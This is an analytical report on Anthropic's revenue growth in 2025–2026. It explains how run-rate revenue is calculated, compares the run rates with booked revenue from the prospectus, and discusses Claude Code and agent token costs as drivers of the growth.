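# Anthropic's revenue growth from $1 billion to $30 billion and how it compares with other companies in history

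## What run-rate revenue is and how Anthropic calculates it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with other former researchers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and still run it. Its product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out longer office tasks. Customers can buy a subscription at a fixed monthly price, or they can connect their own software to Claude through an API (application programming interface) and pay for what that software uses.

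Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). In early April 2026, the company announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. A week later, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news company Axios, wrote in its article *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) that he had looked for a company in any industry or era that had grown so fast at that size without relying on acquisitions, and had found none.

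Those dollar figures are run rates, not amounts that Anthropic collected over a year. Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue is the amount that a company recognizes in its accounts for a completed period under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). A bakery that opened in May and sold $10,000 worth of bread in June has a run rate of $120,000, but its booked revenue by the end of June might be $15,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* describes a run rate as "a snapshot annualised, not audited annual revenue".

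### The formula

GAAP has no rule for calculating a run rate, so each company picks its own method. In May 2026, the Reuters Breakingviews columnist Kwok warned in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story* that industry definitions "can be slippery". By then Anthropic had announced several run rates that year, usually alongside a funding round or a partnership. The software developer Willison (2026), who collected the announcements on his blog, at first assumed that Anthropic, like most companies, multiplied its latest month's revenue by 12. Two days later, a second post by Willison (2026) quoted a more exact description that Kwok had obtained from "a person familiar with the matter".

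The description was right. Anthropic set out the same formula in its prospectus, the document that a company must file before it sells shares to the public, which appeared on October 26, 2026 as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That version had the formula but not the result, as the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, noted. An amendment of November 10 supplied the number, about $81 billion as of October 31, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reported along with the method:

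**run-rate revenue = (consumption fees of the last 28 days × 13) + (subscription fees of one month × 12)**

Consumption fees rise and fall with use, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. For Claude Opus 5.5, a model for coding and professional work, the company charges $4 per million tokens that the model reads and $20 per million that it writes, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. A customer who has Opus read a million tokens of code and write 100,000 tokens of corrections therefore pays $6. Subscriptions cost $20 a month for the basic individual plan and $100 or $200 for plans with higher limits. Large companies often pay both a fee for each employee and token charges. In the first nine months of 2026, consumption fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue and subscriptions 21%, so most of the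 run rate comes from the 28-day half of the formula.

Processing those tokens takes compute, the chips and data-center capacity that Anthropic uses to train and run its models. Compute is the company's largest operating expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites the prospectus. Run-rate revenue measures sales and doesn't subtract this expense, so a company can have an enormous run rate while losing money.

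Thirteen 28-day windows make 364 days, one short of a year. Anthropic probably uses 28-day windows because they are all the same length, unlike calendar months. A company with steady daily sales takes in 11% more in March than in February because March has three more days, and multiplying each month's sales by 12 would make its run rate rise by the same 11%. A 28-day window also contains exactly four of each weekday, which matters if offices use Claude less at weekends. Subscribers pay the same amount in February as in March, so multiplying by 12 works for subscription revenue.

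Anthropic probably used this formula for the $9 billion and $30 billion figures too, though it announced both before the method became public. A different formula would hardly change the growth between them. With steady sales, multiplying 28 days of revenue by 13 gives a result within about 2% of multiplying a 30- or 31-day month's revenue by 12, a small difference compared with a tripling.

### What one unusual month does

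Suppose a hypothetical company bills the way Anthropic does. Its customers ran up $2 billion in consumption fees over the last 28 days, and its subscribers pay $500 million a month. Multiplying the consumption fees by 13 gives $26 billion, and multiplying the subscription fees by 12 gives $6 billion, for a run rate of $32 billion. If consumption fees in those 28 days had been 10% higher or lower, with everything else unchanged, the run rate would have been $2.6 billion higher or lower.

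| 28-day window | Consumption fees | × 13 | Subscriptions × 12 | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $2.0 billion | $26.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Strong | $2.2 billion | $28.6 billion | $6.0 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Weak | $1.8 billion | $23.4 billion | $6.0 billion | $29.4 billion |

An extra $200 million in sales adds $2.6 billion to the run rate. If those sales reflect a lasting rise in use, $34.6 billion is the better guide to the company's current position. If they came from a client's one-off project, the company will collect the $200 million only once, even though the run rate includes it 13 times.

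Willison cited a possible example from Axios, in which an AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison multiplied that by 12 to get $6 billion of run-rate revenue from one client. Anthropic had just announced a run rate above $47 billion, so the client could in principle account for about an eighth of it. But the story comes from one unnamed consultant, and the overspending may not have happened in the period used to calculate the $47 billion.

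Annualized figures are fairly reliable for a traditional software company, whose customers pay for a set number of licenses. Anthropic's customers mostly have no such commitment. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come on September 30, 2026. Ehsan calculates that the run rate on that date was about $71 billion, so the contracts covered roughly ten weeks of sales at that pace. The rest of the annualized figure depended on customers continuing to use Claude as much as they had in September.

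### Why the run rate exceeds the past year's revenue

A run rate extends the latest pace of sales over twelve months, while booked revenue for the past year includes the earlier months, when a growing company sold less. Suppose a company sells $1 billion in January and 10% more in each month after that. In December it sells $2.85 billion. Multiplying that by 12 gives a run rate of $34.2 billion, but the company's actual sales from January to December total $21.4 billion. The run rate is 60% higher only because sales grew. Without growth the two numbers would be equal, and in a shrinking company the run rate would be lower.

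Anthropic grew faster than 10% a month over most of this period, so the gap between its run rate and its revenue over the previous twelve months was wider than it would be at that growth rate. Based on Sacra's figures, it booked about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, half its run rate on that date.

Annualizing a shorter period of booked revenue gives a figure closer to the run rate. Ehsan multiplies the September quarter's $16.956 billion by four to get about $67.8 billion. This is still well below the $81 billion run rate for October 31 because the midpoint of the quarter was in mid-August, while the midpoint of the 28-day window was in mid-October.

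Kwok preferred to annualize revenue from a longer period. In her May column, she added Anthropic's $4.8 billion for the March quarter to the $10.9 billion the company expected for the June quarter, then doubled the sum to get about $31 billion a year. Anthropic was announcing $47 billion at the time. Using six months of revenue protects against a fluke month, but much of the information is out of date. Her figure turned out to be far too low. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic booked $17 billion in the September quarter alone. Kwok's estimate would have been closer if customers had cut back over the summer.

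### The limits that Anthropic states

Anthropic says in the prospectus that run-rate revenue does not replace GAAP revenue and is not a forecast. According to EconoTimes, it adds that the figure relies on internal data that no outside party has verified, and that actual revenue may differ materially.

Willison argued in May that Anthropic was very unlikely to have invented its unverified run rates, because it had published them while raising money, and lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. That seems right, but a company can still choose when to announce a true number. Before the prospectus, Anthropic chose its own dates, so it had an incentive to announce run rates after four strong weeks rather than four weak ones.

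Anthropic names holidays as one source of distortion. If customers of the invented company above spent half as much as usual in Christmas week, consumption fees for the window would drop from $2 billion to $1.75 billion. The actual loss would be $250 million, but the run rate would drop by $3.25 billion because the calculation multiplies those fees by 13. Christmas may have lowered the $9 billion figure in this way, because a 28-day window ending on December 31, 2025 would include Christmas week. If so, $9 billion was a little below Anthropic's ordinary pace at the time, and the climb from there to $30 billion looks slightly steeper than it was, though the size of the effect is unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also mentions claims that seasonal patterns lower usage in the third quarter.

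The run rate can also include charges to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. When the company closes such an account, the fees stop, but the last run rate had already projected them over a full year. Anthropic estimates, according to Sacra, that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of booked revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The same share of an $81 billion run rate would be about $4 billion to $5.7 billion. Booked revenue includes these charges too, but revenue booked for a past quarter doesn't assume that the customer will stay.

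### Measuring the growth

A growth factor is the later figure divided by the earlier one. Going from $9 billion to $30 billion is a factor of 30 ÷ 9, or 3.3. (In percentages that is growth of 233%, not 333%, because the original $9 billion does not count as growth.)

Factors are awkward to compare when the periods differ. Anthropic's run rate grew by a factor of 9 in the twelve months of 2025 and then by a factor of 3.3 in about three months, and it takes some arithmetic to see which was faster. Doubling time does the job. It is how long a figure would take to double at its current growth rate:

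**doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln (growth factor)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic announced the $30 billion figure on April 6, 2026, 96 days after the end of 2025, so the doubling time was 96 × 0.693 ÷ 1.204, or about 55 days. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 115 days. Growth in early 2026 was therefore roughly twice as fast as in 2025, even though run-rate revenue grew by a much smaller factor.

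At that speed, even a 28-day window lags slightly behind current sales. Its average day is two weeks before its end, so if sales double every 55 days, sales on the last day are nearly 20% above the window's average. The run rate of a company growing this fast is far above its revenue for the past year but somewhat below its current daily pace.

All of these measures also depend on whether revenue is counted gross or net. Gross revenue is everything the end customer pays, and net revenue is what remains after a reseller, such as a cloud company that offers Claude to its own customers, takes its share. Anthropic reports gross revenue, while OpenAI, as Kwok points out, subtracts what it shares with Microsoft, so the two companies' figures are not quite comparable.

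## The figures from 2023 to late 2026, checked against booked revenue

Anthropic published its run rate only occasionally, and journalists and analysts reported other figures in between. The twelve figures below run from January 2024 to October 31, 2026, the latest date for which Anthropic has published a run rate. Sacra's profile, which covers events well into November, has no newer figure. Each growth factor and doubling time measures the change since the row above.

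| Date | Run rate | Kind of figure | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | Press report | – | – |
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion | Company statement | 11.5 | 100 days |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | Press report | 4.0 | 98 days |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Company statement | 1.25 | 96 days |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Company statement | 1.8 | 163 days |
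| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Company statement | 1.56 | 67 days |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | Press report | 1.36 | 48 days |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | Company statement | 1.58 | 49 days |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Company statement | 1.57 | 60 days |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Press report | 1.38 | 165 days |
| September 30, 2026 | about $71 billion | Calculation | 1.09 | 479 days |
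| October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | Company statement | 1.14 | 163 days |

Several sources give only a month. The doubling times for those rows use an assumed date of the 15th, or March 5 for the $19 billion figure, and a different day would change them.

### Where the run rates come from

Seven of the twelve figures are Anthropic's own. Anthropic (2025) gave the $1 billion and $5 billion figures in September 2025, when it announced a $13 billion funding round. Anthropic (2026) reported $14 billion on February 12, when it announced its next round. Anthropic (2026) reported $30 billion when it announced an agreement to use chips from Google and Broadcom, and in the same sentence gave approximately $9 billion for the end of 2025. The company's copy of that announcement is undated, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) covered it on April 6.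 On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced another round and mentioned that its run rate had crossed $47 billion earlier that month. The October figure comes from the prospectus.

Three of these figures are minimums, because Anthropic wrote that its run rate was "over" $5 billion, had "surpassed" $30 billion and had "crossed" $47 billion. The true numbers were a little higher, but nobody outside the company knows exactly how much.

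The weakest press figure is probably the first, $87 million for January 2024. Both Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026) give it, but InterCapital credits its series to Bloomberg, CNBC and Anthropic together, so it is unclear who first reported the number. Futurum Group also gives the $19 billion figure for March 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) gives the $4 billion figure for July 2025.

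The $65 billion run rate for the end of July 2026 is better supported. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* took it from Bloomberg, along with a leaked figure for second-quarter revenue. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported the second-quarter figure from documents that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors, and warned that it could still change. The prospectus gives nearly the same figure, $11.555 billion.

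That leaves September 30, which is Ehsan's own calculation.

### How fast each stage was

Anthropic's run rate grew from $87 million in January 2024 to $5 billion in August 2025, doubling at a very even pace of about once every 100 days. Anthropic said the climb from $1 billion to $5 billion took eight months, which gives a doubling time of 105 days. The research group Epoch AI counted seven months in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), which gives 91 days.

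Growth then slowed. Between August and the end of 2025, the run rate rose from $5 billion to $9 billion, a pace that would double it about every five months. The average doubling time for 2025 as a whole was shorter, at 115 days (nearly four months), because it includes the faster growth of spring and summer.

Growth sped up again in early 2026 and became much faster than ever before. The run rate went from $9 billion to $30 billion in 96 days, doubling about every eight weeks, and most of the acceleration came late in that period. The doubling time was 67 days up to February 12 and 48 days from then to April 6. The 48-day figure doesn't depend on the estimated date of the $19 billion run rate. Rounding also makes little difference. If "approximately $9 billion" meant anything from $8.5 billion to $9.5 billion, the doubling time for the whole 96 days was between 53 and 58 days.

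The growth rate after April 6 is less certain because Anthropic said only that its run rate crossed $47 billion "earlier this month", meaning May. If it crossed on May 1, the run rate was doubling every 39 days, and if it crossed on May 27, every 79 days. In either case, the run rate rose by $17 billion in less than two months.

Growth slowed sharply after May. The figure rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a factor of 1.25 in 92 days. At that pace, doubling would take over nine months. The July figure is a minimum, so the true doubling time was probably longer.

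The slowdown looks much milder in dollars. Anthropic added $21 billion to its run rate in the 96 days to April 6 and $16 billion in the 92 days to October 31. Its daily gain in dollars fell by about a fifth, while its percentage growth rate fell by about four-fifths. The percentage rate fell more because the run rate was $65 billion at the start of the second period, up from $9 billion at the start of the first.

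If Ehsan's September figure of $71 billion is right, growth slowed to a doubling time of 16 months in August and September, then picked up in October. Steady growth from July to October would have put the run rate at about $75 billion on September 30. The $4 billion difference affects whether October, viewed alone, looks like a rebound or a continuation of steady growth.

### Two claims about the growth

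In February 2026 Anthropic stated that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. For the latest year, the claim holds narrowly if growth is measured from February to February, as the company did. At the pace of early 2025, the run rate on February 12 of that year would have been about $1.36 billion, and the $14 billion run rate of February 2026 is 10.3 times that. The table shows ninefold growth for 2025 because it measures the calendar year.

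Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but InterCapital writes that Dario Amodei told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in that quarter alone. None of Anthropic's figures grew that much in the quarter. Amodei probably meant an annualized rate, since a business that tripled every quarter for a year would end it 81 times larger (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic did not keep up that pace.

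### Booked revenue

The prospectus made Anthropic's booked revenue public. The company booked $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), a news agency report that quotes the filing. Sacra gives the 2025 figure as $4.585 billion. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of 9.4 in 2024 and 11.9 in 2025.

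The quarterly figures are more useful for checking the run rate. A November 2 amendment to the prospectus gave the figures for the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, compared them with those for the second quarter and for the third quarter of 2025.

Revenue for the first and fourth quarters of 2025 has to be calculated by subtraction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) gives $1.163 billion for the first half, and Lipschultz and Metz give $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first. Sacra gives $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the last three.

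| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $376 million | – |
| April–June 2025 | $787 million | 109% |
| July–September 2025 | $1,382 million | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | $2,040 million | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4,731 million | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11,555 million | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16,956 million | 47% |

These figures follow the same pattern as the run rates: growth slowed through 2025, jumped in early 2026 and slowed again in the summer. Revenue grew by about 47% in both the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The fastest growth in the company's history came just after the first of those quarters, so one quarter's growth of about 47% has once before been a poor guide to the next quarter's.

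Growth also slowed in dollar terms over the summer. Anthropic booked $6.8 billion more revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, and $5.4 billion more in the third than in the second.

Rounding has produced small disagreements in the coverage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, describes revenue for the first half of 2026 as roughly 13.5 times that of a year earlier, which is $16.3 billion divided by $1.2 billion. The unrounded figures give 14.0 times, which matches the 1,300% growth in the filing.

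Annual accounts in a US prospectus must be audited. The 2026 figures are interim ones and, as Rijo notes, unaudited.

### Testing one series against the other

Willison mentioned in May that the technology writer Ed Zitron had been extremely skeptical of the $30 billion figure, and predicted that the real numbers would come out when Anthropic filed to go public. Those numbers are now out, so the run rate can be checked against booked revenue. A run rate is the current pace of revenue, expressed as an annual figure, while booked revenue is the total recorded over a period. Given the run rate at the start and end of a period, and an assumption about how it grew in between, one can estimate the revenue for that period and compare it with the booked total.

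If a run rate grows at a steady percentage rate, its average over the period is:

**average run rate = (end − start) ÷ ln (end ÷ start)**

If Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by a steady percentage from $9 billion to $30 billion, it averaged $17.4 billion over the climb (21 divided by 1.204, the natural log of 30/9). This is below the midpoint of $19.5 billion because a company growing that way spends more time at the lower levels. A quarter at that average pace produces about $4.4 billion of sales. Anthropic booked $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

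The company's accounts show slightly more revenue than the run rates imply. If the April figure were exaggerated, the accounts would tend to show less.

The same calculation works less well for 2025. Growth from $1 billion to $9 billion gives an average run rate of 8 ÷ 2.197, or $3.6 billion, but Anthropic booked $4.6 billion, about a quarter more. The estimate is low partly because growth was uneven. At a constant percentage rate of growth, the run rate would have been $3.9 billion in mid-August, but it was already above $5 billion. Including the August figure in the calculation raises the estimate to $4.1 billion.

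Timing explains most of the remaining difference. Because of the 28-day window, the figure for December 31 reflects the pace in mid-December. Moving every run rate back by two weeks brings the estimate for 2025 to about $4.45 billion, within 3% of the figure in the accounts.

Both corrections also apply to the other periods. The first quarter of 2026 needs a third, because Anthropic announced the $30 billion run rate six days after the quarter ended, so the simple estimate of $4.4 billion includes a little growth from April. The table below uses every run rate in the series except the two with the least certain dates (July 2025 and March 2026), dates each one two weeks earlier, and assumes steady growth between them.

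| Period | Sales implied by the run rates | Booked revenue | Booked compared with implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.40 billion | $0.39 billion | 3% lower |
| 2025 | $4.45 billion | $4.59 billion | 3% higher |
| January–March 2026 | $4.70 billion | $4.73 billion | 1% higher |
| April–June 2026 | $12.15 billion | $11.56 billion | 5% lower |
| July–September 2026 | $17.09 billion | $16.96 billion | 1% lower |

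The two series agree to within 5% in every period. Many of the inputs are rounded, so some of this closeness is surely luck. The largest gap, in the second quarter of 2026, depends heavily on when in May the run rate crossed $47 billion. The table uses May 15, but if the date was May 25, the implied sales fall to $11.7 billion and the gap almost disappears.

The accounts fit a run rate of $30 billion on April 6 better than one of $25 billion, but they can't be used to distinguish $30 billion from, say, $29 billion. If the true run rate had been $25 billion and Anthropic had overstated it by a fifth, the implied sales for the first quarter would drop to about $4.3 billion, and booked revenue would be 10% higher than that instead of 1%.

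The test also lends some support to the poorly sourced figure of $87 million for January 2024. It implies 2024 sales close to the $386 million that Anthropic booked, while a starting figure of $120 million implies about $440 million, which is too high. The test is less helpful with the puzzle about September 2026. Ehsan's $71 billion implies third-quarter sales of $17.1 billion, and the $75 billion of a smooth path implies about $17.5 billion. The accounts show $16.96 billion, which favors Ehsan's figure, but by less than the margin of error.

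Second-quarter revenue also shows that the April figure did not depend on one unusually good month. Anthropic booked $11.6 billion from April to June. It would have booked about $7.5 billion if sales had stayed at their April 6 rate, and less if sales had fallen back after an unusually good four weeks.

All of these figures come from Anthropic's own records, so their agreement shows that the company described the same business in its announcements and its accounts, but it isn't an outside check of the billing data. It also doesn't help settle the dispute over gross and net revenue, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full in its accounts too. But anyone who claims that Anthropic invented the $30 billion would now also have to claim that it falsified its prospectus.

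### How much of the $30 billion Anthropic had booked

When Anthropic announced a run rate of $30 billion, its booked revenue for the twelve months to March 31, 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of that figure. Its total revenue since its founding was $9.7 billion as of the same date, and almost half of that came from the first quarter of 2026.

Headlines that shortened "run-rate revenue" to "revenue" overstated the company's booked revenue by a factor of more than three. For a company whose sales grow 10% a year, the same mistake would overstate revenue by only a few percent.

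The April figure was, however, much too low as a guide to the following year. Anthropic booked $28.5 billion from April to September, roughly as much in six months as it would have booked in a year at the April pace. Its revenue over the previous twelve months rose to $19.7 billion at the end of June and $35.3 billion at the end of September. That twelve-month total probably passed $30 billion around the beginning of September, about five months after the announcement, when the run rate was close to $70 billion.

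## What customers bought and which customers drove the growth

Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, with $26.3 billion from consumption fees and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to Sacra. The mix hardly changed over that period. Consumption fees were $13.1 billion in the first half, or 80% of revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That leaves $13.2 billion for the third quarter, or 78% of that quarter's revenue.

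This split describes how customers pay, not whether they are businesses or consumers. A company on the basic Enterprise plan pays $20 a month for each employee plus token charges, so if its staff use Claude heavily, most of its bill is consumption.

Before the prospectus came out, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that businesses accounted for roughly 80% of revenue. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* put the share at more than 80%, and InterCapital put it at 85%, also before the prospectus. If businesses paid all the fees for metered use, these estimates would imply that those fees brought in 79% of revenue, business subscriptions 1–6% and consumer subscriptions 15–20%. The true share of business subscriptions is probably somewhat higher, because individuals also pay for extra use when they exceed their plan's limits.

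Metered use also dominated in 2025. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic told investors that summer that its API brought in $3.1 billion, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI's. The $3.1 billion must be an annualized or projected figure, since the company booked only $1.2 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic's total run rate that summer was between $4 billion and $5 billion.

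Claude has a small consumer audience compared with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost.

### How Claude Code works

Anthropic released Claude Code, its tool for programmers, as a research preview in February 2025, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The full launch followed in the middle of that year.

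A programmer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as finding out why some users can't log in and fixing the problem. Claude Code searches the project's files, opens the ones that look relevant, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries something else. The programmer checks the finished changes before accepting them. Software that chooses its own next step in this way is called an agent. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the average developer using Claude Code spent 20 hours a week with it.

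Agents use far more tokens than chats do, mainly because the model has no memory of its own between steps. Each time it has to decide what to do next, the software sends it the whole record of the task so far: the instructions, the files it has opened, the commands it has run and their results. The record gets longer with every step, and the model reads all of it again. If the record starts at *c* tokens and each of *n* steps adds *d* more, then

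**tokens read = n × c + d × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2**

A hypothetical bug fix takes 40 steps. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more, of which Claude writes 500 and the rest is file contents and test results. Because Claude rereads all the earlier text at each step, it reads 2.36 million tokens in total (800,000 from rereading the starting material and 1.56 million from rereading what the steps added) and writes 20,000. At Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the fix costs $9.84.

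Customers rarely need to pay that much, because Anthropic discounts text that the model has already read (prompt caching). Only 98,000 of the 2.36 million tokens in the example are new. If the rest cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill would drop to $1.70.

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat question | 500 | 500 | $0.012 |
| 40-step bug fix, no caching | 2,360,000 | 20,000 | $9.84 |
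| 40-step bug fix, with caching | 2,360,000 | 20,000 | $1.70 |

Even with the discount, the bug fix costs about 140 times as much as the chat question. Cost also rises faster than the number of steps. An 80-step task would have Claude read 7.9 million tokens, more than three times as many as the 40-step task.

A developer who hands over ten such fixes a day, 20 days a month, would run up $340 in monthly fees. Enterprise users who don't write code spend much less, averaging under $75 a month, according to Rijo's account of the prospectus.

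Agents can also work in parallel. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At Opus 5.5's list prices, that would cost between $840, if the agents only read, and $4,200, if they only wrote. The project was Anthropic's own, but a customer could run up a similar bill in a day without anyone typing. Employers have found such bills hard to predict. Tom Lauricella, who interviewed Rolfes for Morningstar, mentioned corporations whose spending had gone from nothing to $10 million because it depended on what individual developers did. Rolfes replied with the example of Uber, which supposedly decided its bill was far too high.

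The price of a given task has been falling. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, Opus 5, but Anthropic says customers' cost per task fell by about 40%, so the new model must also use about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work. After a 40% cut, customers have to run two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay level.

Customers may well spend more overall when token prices fall. Rolfes points to July 2026 data from Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and gives them access to AI models. The average price per token on its platform fell 13.6% while the number of tokens rose 59%, so total spending rose 37%.

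### Claude Code's share of the growth

Anthropic said that Claude Code had a revenue run rate of over $500 million in August 2025. VentureBeat reports that the run rate reached $1 billion within six months of launch. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*. The end-of-2025 figure below is an estimate based on the VentureBeat and Axios reports.

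| Date | Claude Code | All of Anthropic | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $500 million | over $5 billion | about 10% |
| End of 2025 | $1.0–1.25 billion | about $9 billion | 11–14% |
| February 12, 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

Claude Code's revenue grew faster than the rest of the company's. Its run rate more than doubled in the six weeks to February 12, while Anthropic's total run rate was doubling every 67 days. Claude Code's weekly users also doubled in those weeks, and VentureBeat reports that business subscriptions quadrupled.

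Between the end of December and February 12, Anthropic's run rate rose by $5 billion. Claude Code contributed at least $1.25 billion of this, or about a quarter. Most of the increase came from other sources, so VentureBeat's description of Anthropic's growth as "to a remarkable degree, a single-product story" is too strong if taken literally.

Claude Code's share of the $30 billion in April is unknown. Rolfes, who calls Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" for Anthropic's growth, was still using the February figure months later. Claude Code's revenue also excludes some of what programmers spend on Claude, because companies that make other coding tools buy Claude through the API and build it into their products.

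### What set off the acceleration in early 2026

Many people date the surge in Anthropic's sales to the release of its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late November 2025. A similar explanation, which You and Bye offer as one possibility, is that coding agents reached a critical threshold around that time and their use grew very quickly. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from the earlier model GPT-3, then reached $1 billion of annualized revenue in 2023 with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

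A modest improvement in a model can make an agent much more valuable to a company because errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 40-step task 45% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 67% of the time. Real agents recover from many mistakes, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

Anthropic's revenue growth sped up after it released Opus 4.5. Kahn wrote in early December 2025 that new models from OpenAI and Google had beaten Claude on some coding tests, and that Opus 4.5 had put Anthropic back on top of most leaderboards. Anthropic's run rate had been doubling about every five months in the autumn. After New Year, the doubling time fell to about two months and then to seven weeks.

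OpenAI's figures are better evidence because they help rule out a boom that lifted all AI companies equally. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $55 billion at the end of March. Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion and $30 billion leaves about $21 billion and $25 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate therefore grew by about a fifth that quarter while Anthropic's more than tripled, so most of the increase came from Anthropic. You and Bye warn against taking calculations from these reports literally, and OpenAI depends more on consumers, but the gap is too wide for rounding to explain.

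Business customers also seem to choose models based on performance. Kahn gives two examples from before Opus 4.5. The design software company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a product that writes working apps. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some work in Excel and PowerPoint.

The slowdown of summer 2026 also lends some support to the idea that sales had surged because an Anthropic model pulled ahead of its rivals. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competing ones. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But Anthropic also cut prices that summer, and growth would probably have slowed anyway at a $65 billion run rate.

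The timing raises some problems for this explanation. Opus 4.5 was on sale for the last five weeks of 2025, but booked revenue grew more slowly in the fourth quarter than in any other quarter that year. The fastest growth came between February and April 2026, three or four months after the release. Large companies may take that long to test a tool, approve it and give it to their staff, and Christmas probably added to the delay. But the growth may also have had other causes.

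One of them is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026. Rijo quotes the prospectus as saying that early adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". But Claude Code earned little in its first weeks, so Cowork could have outpaced it and still added almost nothing to a $30 billion run rate.

Publicity may also have contributed to the growth. Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in February, promising to keep Claude free of ads after OpenAI had begun testing them in ChatGPT. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which put it in the news for weeks. VentureBeat wrote in May that Anthropic was "only getting more popular" as the dispute went on.

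Publicity of this kind mostly attracts individuals, who can't account for much of the revenue. Subscriptions, including those that businesses bought, came to about $3.2 billion of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic booked in the first half of 2026. Even if the news coverage had produced every subscription, it would explain only about a fifth of the revenue. The dispute may have hurt Anthropic among companies, as more than a hundred business customers reportedly expressed doubts about staying.

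Fortune (2026) credits advances in cybersecurity as well as coding with attracting new business customers. This fits with the Opus 4.5 explanation, since both are about what the models could do.

Better coding models, sold through Claude Code and the API, are the most likely main cause of the acceleration. The evidence for Opus 4.5 in particular is circumstantial, based on timing and the contrast with OpenAI. Revenue broken down by model and month would settle the question.

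### The number of large customers

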